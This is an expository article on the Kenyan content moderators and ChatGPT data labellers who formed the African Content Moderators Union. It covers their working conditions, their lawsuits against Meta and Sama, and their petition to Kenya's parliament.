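# Leaders of the African Content Moderators Union and of Kenyan data workers

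## The work, the employers and the people who formed the union

Daniel Motaung, Kauna Malgwi, Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi and James Oyange did outsourced online work in Nairobi, Kenya, for major technology companies, and then began to organize other workers. Motaung and Malgwi reviewed posts on Facebook. Oyange reviewed videos on TikTok. Mathenge and Okinyi labelled text that OpenAI used to make its chatbot, ChatGPT, less likely to produce abusive material. On 1 May 2023, workers from these platforms met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, the first union of its kind in Africa.

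Content moderators review posts, videos or text and remove whatever breaks a platform's rules. Data labellers sort and tag examples so that an AI system can learn from them. Both are data workers, and in Nairobi most of them work for a contractor rather than for the company that uses their work.

### From the platform to the worker

Social media companies at first used their own employees to moderate posts. According to Coda Story (2023), as the platforms sought users in hundreds of markets, these teams could no longer keep up with the violent and pornographic posts, so the companies passed the work to contractors. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies the industry at the University of California at Los Angeles, estimates that more than 100,000 people do this work worldwide. Nairobi suited the contractors because it had an educated, largely English-speaking workforce, migrants who could review posts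 in their own languages, and too few jobs.

Sama, an outsourcing company headquartered in California, employed four of the five organizers. It began as a nonprofit called Samasource, calls itself an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Majorel, a Luxembourg company that later merged with its competitor Teleperformance, employed Oyange. Kenyans often call such contractors BPO firms, short for business process outsourcing.

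Perrigo (2022), in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, a TIME magazine investigation, described how Facebook outsourced moderation to Sama. From 2019, Sama's Nairobi office moderated content for all of sub-Saharan Africa, with nearly 200 people who together spoke at least 11 African languages. Facebook wrote the content rules, supplied the software and sent staff from Dublin every few months to give training. Sama recruited the moderators, paid them and set their targets. One moderator, under the pseudonym Idris, said the pressure to work fast came from Sama's managers, who worried about what Facebook would think. Five others said managers regularly told them before the visits from Dublin not to discuss their pay with Facebook's staff.

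Facebook therefore shaped the work closely without being the moderators' formal employer. The lawsuits against its parent company, Meta, are largely about that arrangement, and the issue is unresolved. Ngugi (2026) wrote in November, in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, that the legal fight is testing whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them. The union has since tried to map such subcontracting chains itself. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, it worked with the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io to trace work from 39 African countries through subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

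### Reviewing posts and labelling text

Facebook moderators at Sama had about 50 seconds to decide whether to leave an item up or take it down, though employees told Perrigo that the target varied between 36 and 70 seconds depending on the workload. For a long video, Facebook's guidelines allowed a decision after the first 15 seconds if the title, transcript, top comments and thumbnail looked innocent and neither users nor Facebook's software had flagged a particular moment. A senior colleague, the quality analyst, then reviewed some of the items. If the two disagreed, even about the reason for a removal, the analyst's view stood and the moderator's score fell. Sama expected a score of at least 84%. Meta's spokesperson said the company asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need.

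The labelling for ChatGPT, by contrast, was meant to train a second AI system to detect toxic language, as Perrigo (2023) explained in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. OpenAI needed this detector because GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, repeated some of the violence, sexism and racism in its training data. That data contained hundreds of billions of words from the internet, too many for people to clean by hand. Workers read passages and tagged them by type, and the detector learned from these examples to recognize similar material in new text. OpenAI then built it into ChatGPT, where it could filter out toxic answers before a user saw them. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had contributed to this tool, and said their work also helped to remove toxic text from training data.

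From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some about 100 words long and others well over 1,000. About three dozen workers read them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The work required judgement. For example, one labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a character's consent became unclear should count as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply.

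A moderator's decision takes effect at once on one post, whereas a labeller only supplies one example among many thousands. But the two jobs overlap in practice. The decisions of Facebook's moderators also helped Meta train its detection systems, according to TIME's short profile *Kauna Malgwi* (2024). Journalists also usually call Mathenge and Okinyi "content moderators", although their work for OpenAI was labelling.

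### The Alliance of 2019

The attempt to organize began among the Facebook moderators. Motaung, a South African graduate looking for a first job, answered an advertisement from Sama for Zulu speakers. In *Daniel Motaung*, a first-person account, Motaung (2023) recalls the offer as "a stroke of providence" and admits he had no idea what a content moderator was. He reached Nairobi in March 2019. He says Sama told him what he would be looking at only after he had arrived and been asked to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

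In July he began talking with other moderators who felt the job was not the one they had applied for. They started a WhatsApp group, which soon had more than 100 members. Kenyans in the group objected that they earned around 30% less than their foreign colleagues and had not received medical insurance they said Sama had promised. Others resented new compulsory night shifts. In a letter quoted by Foxglove, a London legal organization that supports the moderators, they accused Sama of "subjecting people to emotional trauma".

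Motaung drafted a petition demanding double pay for everyone, among other things, and threatening a strike if management did not engage with it within seven days. He reasoned that Sama could easily replace any one moderator but could not replace all of them within a month, and its contract obliged it to deliver to Facebook without interruption. The group, by now calling itself the Alliance, presented the petition on 30 July 2019. Two executives joined by video from San Francisco and, according to Motaung and others, dismissed the demands.

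Within days both executives had flown to Nairobi and Sama had suspended Motaung. Three participants told Perrigo that one of the executives met them individually and made them choose between the Alliance and their jobs. Many people withdrew their signatures, and the workers stood down before the seven days ran out. On 20 August Sama dismissed Motaung. He then lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya.

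Motaung says he was drafting papers to make the Alliance a legal union, and believes Sama dismissed him because it found out. Sama's termination letter alleged gross misconduct, citing acts "that could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion", which had disrupted business and put the relationship with Facebook "at great risk". Motaung calls it ridiculous to suppose that he bullied more than 100 colleagues into signing a petition about their own pay. In 2022 the company declined to discuss his case but said it had dismissed three employees who "violated workplace rules". It also said its executives had travelled to hear the staff's concerns in person, and that a pay audit had found employees already earning double the local living wage.

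Sama also insisted that there "never was a strike or labor action". Both sides agree that there was no strike, and Foxglove's *Sama's response to TIME's exposé on Facebook moderators* points out that TIME had reported only a threat to strike. The claim that there was no labor action is hard to reconcile with a signed petition and a deadline. Besides the alleged bullying, Sama's own letter mentions Motaung's leading role in the Alliance and his advice to colleagues not to attend one-on-one meetings with management. It shows that his organizing was among the things Sama held against him. Kenyan law protects employees from dismissal over "past, present or anticipated trade union membership". The letter does not settle whether Motaung pressured anyone, and no court has decided that question.

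Motaung handed the union papers to a colleague before he left, but nothing came of them. One employee told Perrigo that afterwards "nobody dared to speak about it."

### From the TIME reports to the vote

The story became public on 14 February 2022, when TIME published Perrigo's first investigation. It drew on hundreds of pages of documents and interviews with more than a dozen current and former Sama employees, most of them anonymous. Motaung agreed to be named, and that May he sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi. The second investigation, published on 18 January 2023, covered the ChatGPT labellers, four of whom spoke anonymously.

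By then Sama was getting out of both kinds of work. In early 2022 it had ended its contracts with OpenAI eight months ahead of schedule. Sama says it did so because OpenAI, in a separate pilot project, had asked it to collect images in illegal categories; OpenAI calls that a miscommunication. Four employees said their managers attributed the decision to bad publicity from the Facebook story. The dates fit both explanations, since the pilot began in February and Sama's chief executive told colleagues of the decision three days after the story appeared. On 10 January 2023, Sama announced that it would also stop moderating content for Facebook. About 200 people lost their jobs by TIME's first count, and 260 by the organizers'. Sama calls this a business decision unrelated to Motaung's allegations.

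In a statement on the day of the vote, which Africa Solutions Media Hub published, the organizers credited the 2022 report with starting the "wave of legal action and organising" that followed. That is probably fair, but the layoffs must have mattered too. In March 2023, 184 of the Facebook moderators went to court over them, and people who are already losing their jobs have less to fear from joining a union.

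The meeting took place at the Mövenpick Hotel on Monday 1 May, Labour Day. Facebook and TikTok moderators came, as did people who had labelled text for ChatGPT. Foxglove's *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* also mentions YouTube moderators. They resolved to register a union, which was the first formal step, but had not yet registered it. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, a committee of six former employees had organized the vote. TIME reported that Foxglove and the German nonprofit Superrr Lab paid for the event.

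Most accounts put attendance at over 150. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* gives 200 and adds that the attendees covered 14 African languages. The lower figure is safer because the organizers used it themselves and had no reason to undercount.

### The five organizers

**Daniel Motaung** moderated Facebook content for Sama for about five months in 2019. He flew in from South Africa for the vote and told Nation that moderators were paying for the crisis in their industry "with their lives". The organizers' statement calls him a "union organiser". Context's *Mental trauma* (October 2023) calls him the union's founder in a picture caption, but the article says only that the union came about with his help, and "founder" suits the Alliance better.

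**Kauna Malgwi**, a Nigerian who had come to Nairobi to study psychology, also joined Sama in 2019 and reviewed Facebook posts in Hausa. She says she thought she was applying to a call centre; Sama says everyone understood the work before starting. "We know our worth," she said on the day of the vote. "Social media does not exist without us." By September 2024 she was leading the union's Nigeria chapter, according to TIME. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which lists her as a research fellow for 2026–2027, describes her as a leader in the "emerging" union.

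**Richard Mathenge** labelled text for ChatGPT and led a team. Context reports that he did this job at Majorel, but TIME and Mathenge's own *Data Workers Organizing* (2024), a documentary about the union with an accompanying text, place it at Sama. At the vote, he spoke for the labellers, who he said had been "treated as different and less than moderators". Citizen Digital's *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people* (2023) calls him the union's organizer. His own page, from a year later, describes him as a "co-founder" and "current member".

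**Mophat Okinyi** did the same kind of labelling at Sama, reading and tagging thousands of descriptions of sexual abuse and other toxic content. The organizers' statement quotes the other four but not him, so his public part in the vote is harder to trace. But in September 2024, TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024) reported that he had helped start the union and was "now the union's chairperson". He told the magazine that the biggest problem was that workers did not know their rights.

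**James Oyange**, whom friends call Mojez, moderated TikTok content for Majorel for nine months. In April 2023 the company told him it would not renew his contract, in his view because he had spoken up about pay and conditions. The union vote came within weeks and changed how he saw his own case. He told Coda Story he remembered thinking, "This is not a Mojez issue," since 150 people from other platforms had the same complaints. After the meeting he became deeply involved in the union drive, and in 2024 Nonprofit Quarterly identified him as secretary of the organizing committee.

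TIME put Mathenge on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023, and Okinyi and Malgwi on the list for 2024.

### Membership

The union's organizers said it had around 400 members by October 2023. Mathenge told Context that most were Kenyan, with others from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, Ethiopia and South Africa who worked in Nairobi. Sama said it had "applauded" the union's formation, though by then it no longer employed any moderators. The latest published figure, from TIME in September 2024, is more than 400 workers at several companies, which suggests little growth after the first months. Outsiders cannot easily check either number. Mathenge said some members had joined in secret because they feared for their jobs.

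## Motaung and Malgwi on Meta's responsibility for its contractors' workers

Motaung and Malgwi have both sued Meta in Kenya over the work they did at Sama. They argue that Meta owes duties to the people whose work it directs, even when a contractor hires and pays them. Kenya's Court of Appeal set out the arguments on both sides in two judgments of 20 September 2024, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* and *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others*.

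The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, argues that Meta was their real employer and Sama only its agent. She also makes an argument that could win the case even if the court finds that Meta did not employ them. Kenya's Bill of Rights binds companies as well as the state, and Mutemi told the court that a company can violate the rights of people it has no contract with if it has control and authority over them. She cited a 2005 Kenyan judgment, which she read as holding that whoever assigns and supervises outsourced work is liable if the worker comes to harm doing it.

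### The petitions of 2022 and 2023

Motaung sued in May 2022 on behalf of himself and all current and former Facebook moderators at Sama. He says Sama misled him about the job when it recruited him, and his suit includes a claim of human trafficking. He also says the work traumatized moderators, that they did not get adequate care, and that his dismissal in 2019 was union-busting. The Signals Network, which supports Motaung and other whistleblowers, reports in *Ex-Facebook content moderator, whistleblower speaks at UNESCO conference in Paris* that he developed post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and severe depression. His petition cites fifteen articles of the Kenyan constitution, including those on dignity, forced labour, freedom of association and health.

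To tie these claims to Meta, Motaung told Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court (2023) that his work was "directly related to the survival and improvement" of Facebook. His point is that Facebook depends on moderation in a way that a company's product does not depend on outsourced cleaning or catering.

Forty-three moderators filed the second case on 17 March 2023, two months after Sama announced the layoffs. Others joined in April, bringing the total to more than 180. Kiana Monique Arendse is the lead petitioner. Malgwi, who lost her job in the layoffs, is also one of the petitioners, and Platform.coop credits the suit with bringing her international attention.

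These moderators call the layoffs a sham. They say Meta and Sama got rid of them in retaliation for Motaung's petition, while Meta hired Majorel to recruit replacements. In a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, they said they had lost their jobs for trying to organize a union and that Majorel had then blacklisted them. They want the court to declare the terminations invalid, reinstate them, void their non-disclosure agreements and award damages.

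The amount of money at stake is unclear. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya* reproduces a news report that puts the claim at $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million for each petitioner. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the petitioners were asking for one million shillings each, which is less than $8,000. The petition seeks several kinds of damages, and the lawyer may have meant only one of them, but the gap is too large to rely on either figure.

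### Meta's and Sama's defences

The two Meta companies that the moderators sued are based in California and Dublin. The companies' lawyer told the Court of Appeal that neither trades in Kenya or has any "real or virtual presence" there. She said that a foreign company may trade in Kenya only after complying with the Companies Act, and that the judge in Motaung's case had found no evidence that Meta was trading there. On this view, the Kenyan constitution does not apply outside Kenya, and a Kenyan court that applied it to American and Irish companies would be interfering with the sovereignty of other states.

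Mutemi replied that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya, earns money from them and pays the country's digital service tax. She cited an Australian case in which the judges found that an American company was carrying on business in Australia because it had many online customers there. She also argued that the court would not be reaching beyond Kenya, since the alleged violations took place in Nairobi. This second argument seems stronger, because the moderators were not Facebook's customers and their complaints are about what happened in a Nairobi office.

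Meta's other main defence is that it did not employ the moderators. Its lawyer said the contracts explicitly made Sama the employer, and that Meta had no part in recruiting the moderators or deciding on the layoffs. Meta argues that a court should not impose terms on a company that never signed the contract. It also says it could not have obeyed some of the orders the moderators wanted, because it could not change contracts that were not its own and only the immigration department can issue work permits.

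Sama supports Meta on this. It accepts that it was the employer, says its own managers tracked the moderators' work, and describes Meta as only a client buying its services. Majorel's lawyer argued that a court may sometimes infer an employment relationship that no contract states, but need not do so when another company has already accepted that it is the employer. This is a serious argument, but it does not address Mutemi's claim that control can create duties without employment.

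Sama also defends the layoffs as genuine, saying it was leaving content moderation altogether on 31 March 2023 and abolishing every moderator's position, so it did not have to choose whom to keep. It says it told the moderators on 10 January and held four more meetings with them by the end of February. Mutemi replies that the work had not disappeared, because Meta was moving it to Majorel. Both accounts can be accurate, and the dispute largely depends on who the employer was. If it was Sama, the jobs ended when Sama left the business, but if it was Meta, they continued under a new contractor and the moderators lost them for some other reason.

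Sama's lawyer said the moderators had produced only one medical report as evidence of harm, and that it concerned insomnia. He added that they did not need to keep their jobs or stay in Kenya to pursue their claims, and could still win reinstatement at the end of the case. Meta says it requires its contractors to provide industry-leading conditions. Sama argues that it dismissed Motaung lawfully, that a foreigner who does not live in Kenya has no standing to bring such a petition, and that Motaung cannot sue on behalf of people he does not name.

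### Whether Meta can be sued

Meta asked the labour court to remove it from both cases before any trial. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to do so in Motaung's case, but on narrow grounds. Motaung had not obtained the court's permission to serve papers on companies abroad, and Gakeri thought it fair to let him seek it rather than end his claim over a procedural fault. In April Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi rejected Meta's objections in the second case, holding that it was "immaterial" whether the alleged violations occurred in a physical or a virtual space within the court's jurisdiction.

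Meta appealed against both rulings and lost both appeals on 20 September 2024. Meta can therefore be sued in Kenya, as headlines reported, but the Court of Appeal did not find that it does business or employed anyone there. The judges treated these as contested questions of fact, along with whether the violations happened in Kenya at all, and said they were "all matters to be determined in a full hearing." Meta had not supported its applications with sworn evidence. The judges added that a court should throw out a claim without a trial only if it is plainly hopeless. Meta has to defend itself, but it can use the same arguments again at trial and could still win on them.

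A separate case has gone further on whether Meta is present in Kenya. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organization, are suing Meta over posts that they say Facebook's algorithms amplified during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians is the son of a professor whom gunmen killed after such posts. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court refused to strike out the petition. It held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook was operating a content review centre in Nairobi (Sama's office) when the petitioners filed it in December 2022.

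This reasoning would help the moderators a good deal if the labour court followed it, because Motaung and the 2023 group both sued before Sama stopped moderating. But it only concerns where a case can be heard, and a company can operate a centre in Nairobi through a contractor without employing the people who work there.

### Whether Meta was the employer

On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya, ruling on the moderators' request for protection until the trial, found that Meta was their "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was merely its agent, though this finding did not last.

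Ongaya reasoned first that Meta owned the task of moderation and supplied the digital workspace where the moderators did it. Meta also set the rules, supervised the moderators through its software and, in Ongaya's view, used digital measurements to work out their pay. Sama recruited and trained people, provided the building and did the work of a personnel department. The judge also distinguished an employer's duties from a workplace owner's duties under Kenya's safety law, which might apply to Meta even if it was not the employer.

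The evidence behind these findings was thin. Ongaya wrote that the companies had given him "little, no or scanty evidence" about their relationship, and he had not seen the outsourcing contract. Sama alleged that there was another, unidentified contractor between itself and Meta. The finding about pay is also hard to reconcile with Sama employees' accounts in TIME, in which Sama paid the moderators and set their targets. But one moderator's papers weaken Meta's claim that the contracts were explicit. Ongaya noted that her original terms named no employer, though a Sama director had signed the later extension.

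Ongaya's orders were broad:

- Meta and Sama had to suspend the layoffs and extend contracts that were about to expire.
- Meta could not give the moderators' work to Majorel or anyone else unless it kept them employed on terms at least as good.
- Meta and Sama had to provide proper medical and psychiatric care instead of "wellness counselling", and to regularize the immigration status of foreign moderators.

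The judge also told government bodies to review the law on digital work. McLaughlin (2023) pointed out in *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* that those bodies had not taken part in the proceedings.

He encouraged the parties to settle, and in August 2023 they agreed to mediation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The mediation failed in October. The German broadcaster DW reported that the moderators had turned down an offer as too low.

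Meanwhile, the moderators said nobody was paying them, although the court had stopped the layoffs. They asked it to hold Meta in contempt. JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023) reports that they wanted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to pay ten million shillings for each day of the delay. In December Nderi ruled that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached the order. He said the companies had done what they thought was lawful. The ruling did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators wages.

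Foxglove's director, Martha Dark, took comfort in the June ruling, saying "Meta can no longer hide behind outsourcers" in Reuters' *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). Her statement is now out of date, because the Court of Appeal allowed the companies' challenge to Ongaya's ruling in September 2024, on the same day that it kept Meta in both cases. The court said that a judge considering temporary orders should ask whether there is a serious case, whether money could later compensate for the loss, and which side would suffer more in the meantime. It said Ongaya had instead settled facts that belonged to the trial, before anyone had cross-examined a witness. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, adds that the judges objected to orders with no fixed end and thought it unfair to make them before properly hearing the companies.

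The moderators had argued that deportation would cut them off from the courts, which is a good reason for some temporary protection. In their other judgment that day, the judges upheld Nderi's simpler orders from spring 2023, which had kept things as they were. They held only that it was too early for Ongaya to decide who the employer was, so the moderators can make the same argument at trial but can no longer cite the June ruling as settling it.

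Evidence of Meta's control would matter a great deal there. To look for it, five of the union's moderators made data-access requests, which ask a company to disclose the personal data it holds about someone. Malgwi says the results showed that Sama had sent personal data to Meta. If so, Meta received information about individual workers and not just a finished service, but that alone proves little about control. Meta has to know who is using its software, and an ordinary outsourcing client might well receive names and login details. Individual accuracy scores or working hours would be better evidence, especially if Meta used them to decide whom Sama should discipline, pay or dismiss. The transfer may matter more to the moderators' separate complaint that the companies violated their privacy.

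### The cases since the appeal

Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) quotes the moderator Naftali Wambalo calling the delay "a profound failure" of the judicial promise. Arendse said the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family. The group was considering an appeal to the Chief Justice to speed up the process. The rulings would probably not have been final verdicts, since the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes the postponement as delaying progress towards a trial.

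Reports from November 2026 still describe the dispute as unresolved. Nabiswa writes in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for their working conditions. More than four years after Motaung sued, there is no standing decision on whether Meta or Sama wronged the moderators.

In August 2026, 30 former moderators brought another suit against Meta and Sama. They want 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, for trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, under the code name MAE, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not comply. These claims are also untested.

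Sama kept labelling data for Meta after it gave up moderation, but Meta ended that contract as well in April 2026. Sama issued layoff notices affecting 1,108 people, the American broadcaster WHIO reported. Perrigo (2026) revealed on 9 November, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits in a letter to its creditors.

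The liquidation makes Meta's position much more important in practice. While Sama was solvent, the moderators had at least one company that accepted it was their employer and could pay. If they now win against Sama alone, there may be little left to collect. In a statement reported by Ngugi, the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, argues that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefited from their work stays out of reach. It wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing. Kenyan legislators, however, have considered a bill that would limit such lawsuits.

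### UNESCO and the European Parliament

Motaung and Malgwi have also taken their case to international bodies. In February 2023, about two weeks after Gakeri's ruling, Motaung spoke with Perrigo at "Internet for Trust", a conference on regulating social media that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organization, held in Paris. The Signals Network reports that he said moderation should become a profession, with proper training and specialists for graphic material, and that moderators should have a certification programme and unionize to protect themselves from unfair treatment.

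There he said the moderators' conditions were a problem for Facebook's users too. He said companies cannot pick people off the street and have them make important decisions about freedom of speech: "You will end up with wars. You will end up with people dying." This claim is broader than the one in his lawsuit and harder to prove. The Ethiopian petitioners allege that Facebook's failures contributed to a killing, but they mainly blame its algorithms, not the training of moderators in Nairobi.

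Malgwi's appearance at the European Parliament is less well documented. Platform.coop says that she spoke there in support of labour rights for digital workers, but gives no date, committee or event. Code Savvy, in an admiring profile, calls it testimony and says, without explaining how, that it contributed to the passing of the Platform Work Directive, an EU law on people who work through digital platforms. The European Commission had proposed that law in December 2021, more than a year before Malgwi and her colleagues lost their jobs, and it covers platform work done inside the EU, so it would not have protected them in Nairobi. Without a parliamentary record that connects her appearance to the directive, there is no good reason to credit her with contributing to it.

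## Mathenge, Okinyi and Oyange on the conditions of the work

The lawsuits against Meta are largely about who employed the moderators, but Mathenge, Okinyi and Oyange put more weight on the work itself. They argue that reading or watching abuse all day injures people in ways that ordinary employment law does not recognize. They are not asking for this kind of data work to stop, but they say it needs legal rules of its own. *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023) quotes Mathenge as "very proud" of what the labellers did. The Guardian article *'It's destroyed me completely'* (Rowe, 2023) reports that Okinyi thinks of himself as a soldier who took bullets for ChatGPT's users.

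### The petition to the National Assembly

In July 2023 Mathenge, Okinyi and two other former ChatGPT labellers, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly. A public petition is a formal request that the Assembly investigate a matter or change the law. It is not a lawsuit, although some news reports called the papers court documents. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, the four wanted the Assembly to:

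- investigate Sama and the other companies in Kenya that do moderation and AI work for Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI
- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected the young Kenyans who do this work
- have licences withdrawn from companies that contribute to exploiting them
- pass a law on the outsourcing of harmful and dangerous technology work
- amend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers
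- amend the occupational health law so that exposure to harmful content counts as an occupational hazard

The case for separate rules depends mostly on the last of these. Kenyan employers already have to provide a safe workplace, as Musa Nyandusi, the labour ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, told Wangari (2024) in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*. That general duty may already cover the labellers, but one who falls ill first has to persuade someone that reading text is dangerous, and the employer can answer that an office with desks and a counsellor is safe. If the law named harmful content as a hazard, labellers would not have to prove that it is one. Nyandusi also said the government had found loopholes in its safety policy, though the ministry had declined to comment on the petition.

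The demand about licences is harder to defend. The petitioners also complained that they lost their income when Sama stopped working for OpenAI, and closing more contractors would put more people out of work.

Cori Crider, a director of Foxglove, which supported the petition, told Rowe that she did not expect the government to respond soon, and she was right. The Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) gives the status of 118 petitions on 20 August 2026, but not this one. The tracker covers petitions that the Speaker or another member has presented or conveyed to the House, so the labellers' petition probably never got that far. If so, no committee had a deadline for reporting on it. The reason is unclear. The tracker's petition numbers for 2023 run up to 82 with nearly 30 missing, so other petitions may have stalled at the same point.

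The Assembly did act on other petitions about technology. It received a petition to ban TikTok on 15 August 2023, about a month after the labellers filed theirs, and adopted the committee's report on it in February 2026. Motorcycle taxi and delivery riders who work through apps got a faster response. They asked for legal recognition and protection, which is fairly close to what the labellers wanted, and the Assembly adopted a report on their petition less than seven months after receiving it.

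AFP (2025) reported in October that Kenya, like many other countries, had no law regulating data annotation. The work has remained harmful since the petition. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Nairobi's Data Labelers Association, told AFP that image labellers have to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and trace their outlines.

### What the labellers agreed to

The petitioners said Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". They then had to read and sort descriptions of child rape, incest, bestiality, suicide and murder.

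Sama first had Mathenge label people and vehicles in images for self-driving cars, then transferred him to the OpenAI work when that project ended. He told Rowe that the passages grew longer and more disturbing as the project went on. Even a labeller who knew exactly what the first week involved had therefore not agreed to what came later. Mathenge also had little freedom to turn work down. He told Kantrowitz that it was the middle of the pandemic, and that getting work in a developing country was "a blessing in itself".

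ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* reports that OpenAI called the work challenging and valuable and said people should do it "humanely and willingly". The company also said it shares its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators, but it did not address the petitioners' specific claims. Six months earlier, it had told Perrigo that its "previous understanding" was that Sama's workers could opt out of any task without penalty and had a limit on their exposure to explicit material.

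That understanding is doubtful. The most junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content. When the project ended, Sama moved most of them to other work without the bonus. If the same happened to anyone who opted out, they would have lost almost 30% of their total pay. Perrigo does not report that any labeller tried to opt out.

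The two sides also disagree about how the work ended. The petitioners say the contract stopped abruptly and Sama sent them home when they were already ill. Sama says it gave full notice and offered everyone a place on another project. According to Perrigo, most of the roughly three dozen labellers moved to other work and the rest lost their jobs. (The petitioners put the number on the project at 51.) Kairu had an offer to label pictures of cars, but he complains that nobody followed up to ask what he was going through.

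### Counselling

In the petition, the labellers said that they "were not afforded psychosocial support" at any point while training ChatGPT, and that they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, anxiety and other illnesses. The claim that they had no support is too strong, going by what two of them have said elsewhere. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that a counsellor did come, but seemed unqualified and asked questions like "What is your name?" Okinyi said the counsellors did not understand what this kind of work does to people, so the sessions "were never productive". Their real complaint, still a serious one, seems to be that the counselling was poor.

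Sama says its employees could see licensed therapists at any hour, alone or in groups, and that their medical benefits covered psychiatrists. The four employees who spoke to Perrigo said sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two of them knew only of group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Kings Korodi, another former ChatGPT labeller, told Wangari that he bought whatever antidepressants he could afford.

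Much of what the workers and Sama say is compatible, since a company can have a therapist available all day and still set targets that leave workers no time to go. But they directly contradict each other on whether requests for therapy were refused, and Sama's appointment records would be the best evidence on that point. OpenAI says Sama was responsible for both pay and mental health. It told Kantrowitz that it had asked Sama for more information about conditions, and that Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation.

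Nobody has publicly tested whether the work caused the illnesses. Caroline Gichie, a clinical psychologist, told Wangari that seeing distressing content for many days in a row can cause PTSD, and that whether it develops into a full disorder depends partly on how a person copes. Her explanation makes the labellers' accounts plausible, but it is not a diagnosis of any of them.

### Oyange's account of TikTok

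Oyange's story is similar, although he worked for a different contractor and watched videos instead of reading text. He says he applied to Majorel to be a Swahili-speaking call centre agent and first heard of content moderation at the interview, without knowing what it was. His job was to remove videos of child abuse, bestiality and self-harm, among other things. He told Wangari that he became afraid to go to sleep after work, because the mind "puts you in the position of a video that you moderated". Hearing a football crowd scream still reminds him of the videos.

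Oyange says he developed insomnia and PTSD, and that Majorel's mental health support was inadequate. *Former TikTok Moderator Threatens Lawsuit in Kenya Over Alleged Trauma* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that in July 2023 he threatened to sue Majorel and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, over the loss of his job and their alleged failure to protect his health. By May 2024 Mutemi was representing him in court, according to Wangari.

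Sven De Cauter, chief executive of Majorel Kenya, replied that the company provided therapists licensed by the health ministry. He said support began at the interview stage, with tests and a mental assessment to make sure candidates could cope. He added that an AI system handled most of the content and passed on only what it could not classify.

The assessment is a real precaution, which the ChatGPT labellers do not mention having had. But it can only predict how someone will react, and Oyange says he fell ill afterwards. The assessment is also hard to reconcile with his account that he did not know what the job was when he went into the interview, unless Majorel explained the job there in enough detail for him to refuse it. De Cauter's point about AI concerns how many videos reach a moderator. It is little guide to how bad they are, since a video can be hard for software to classify and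 still be horrible to watch.

### How many passages a day

Published figures for the ChatGPT labellers' workload differ by a factor of ten. The table compares them, assuming a nine-hour shift with no breaks.

| Who gave the figure | Amount per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Sama | 70 passages | 7.7 minutes |
| Three anonymous Sama employees | 150 to 250 passages | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes |
| Mathenge | 250 to 350 pages | 1.5 to 2.2 minutes |
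| Okinyi | up to 700 passages | 46 seconds |

Sama gave its figure to Perrigo as a direct denial of the employees' one. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

Okinyi's figure of 700 passages a day is possible if most of them were short. Some were only about 100 words long, and 700 of those come to 70,000 words, or 130 words a minute, which is tiring but manageable. At 1,000 words each, he would have had to read about 1,300 words a minute, which is too fast for anyone to read carefully. He also said "up to" 700, so this was his maximum, not his usual daily count. According to Kantrowitz, he was a quality analyst, so he may have got through more passages than the labellers whose work he checked.

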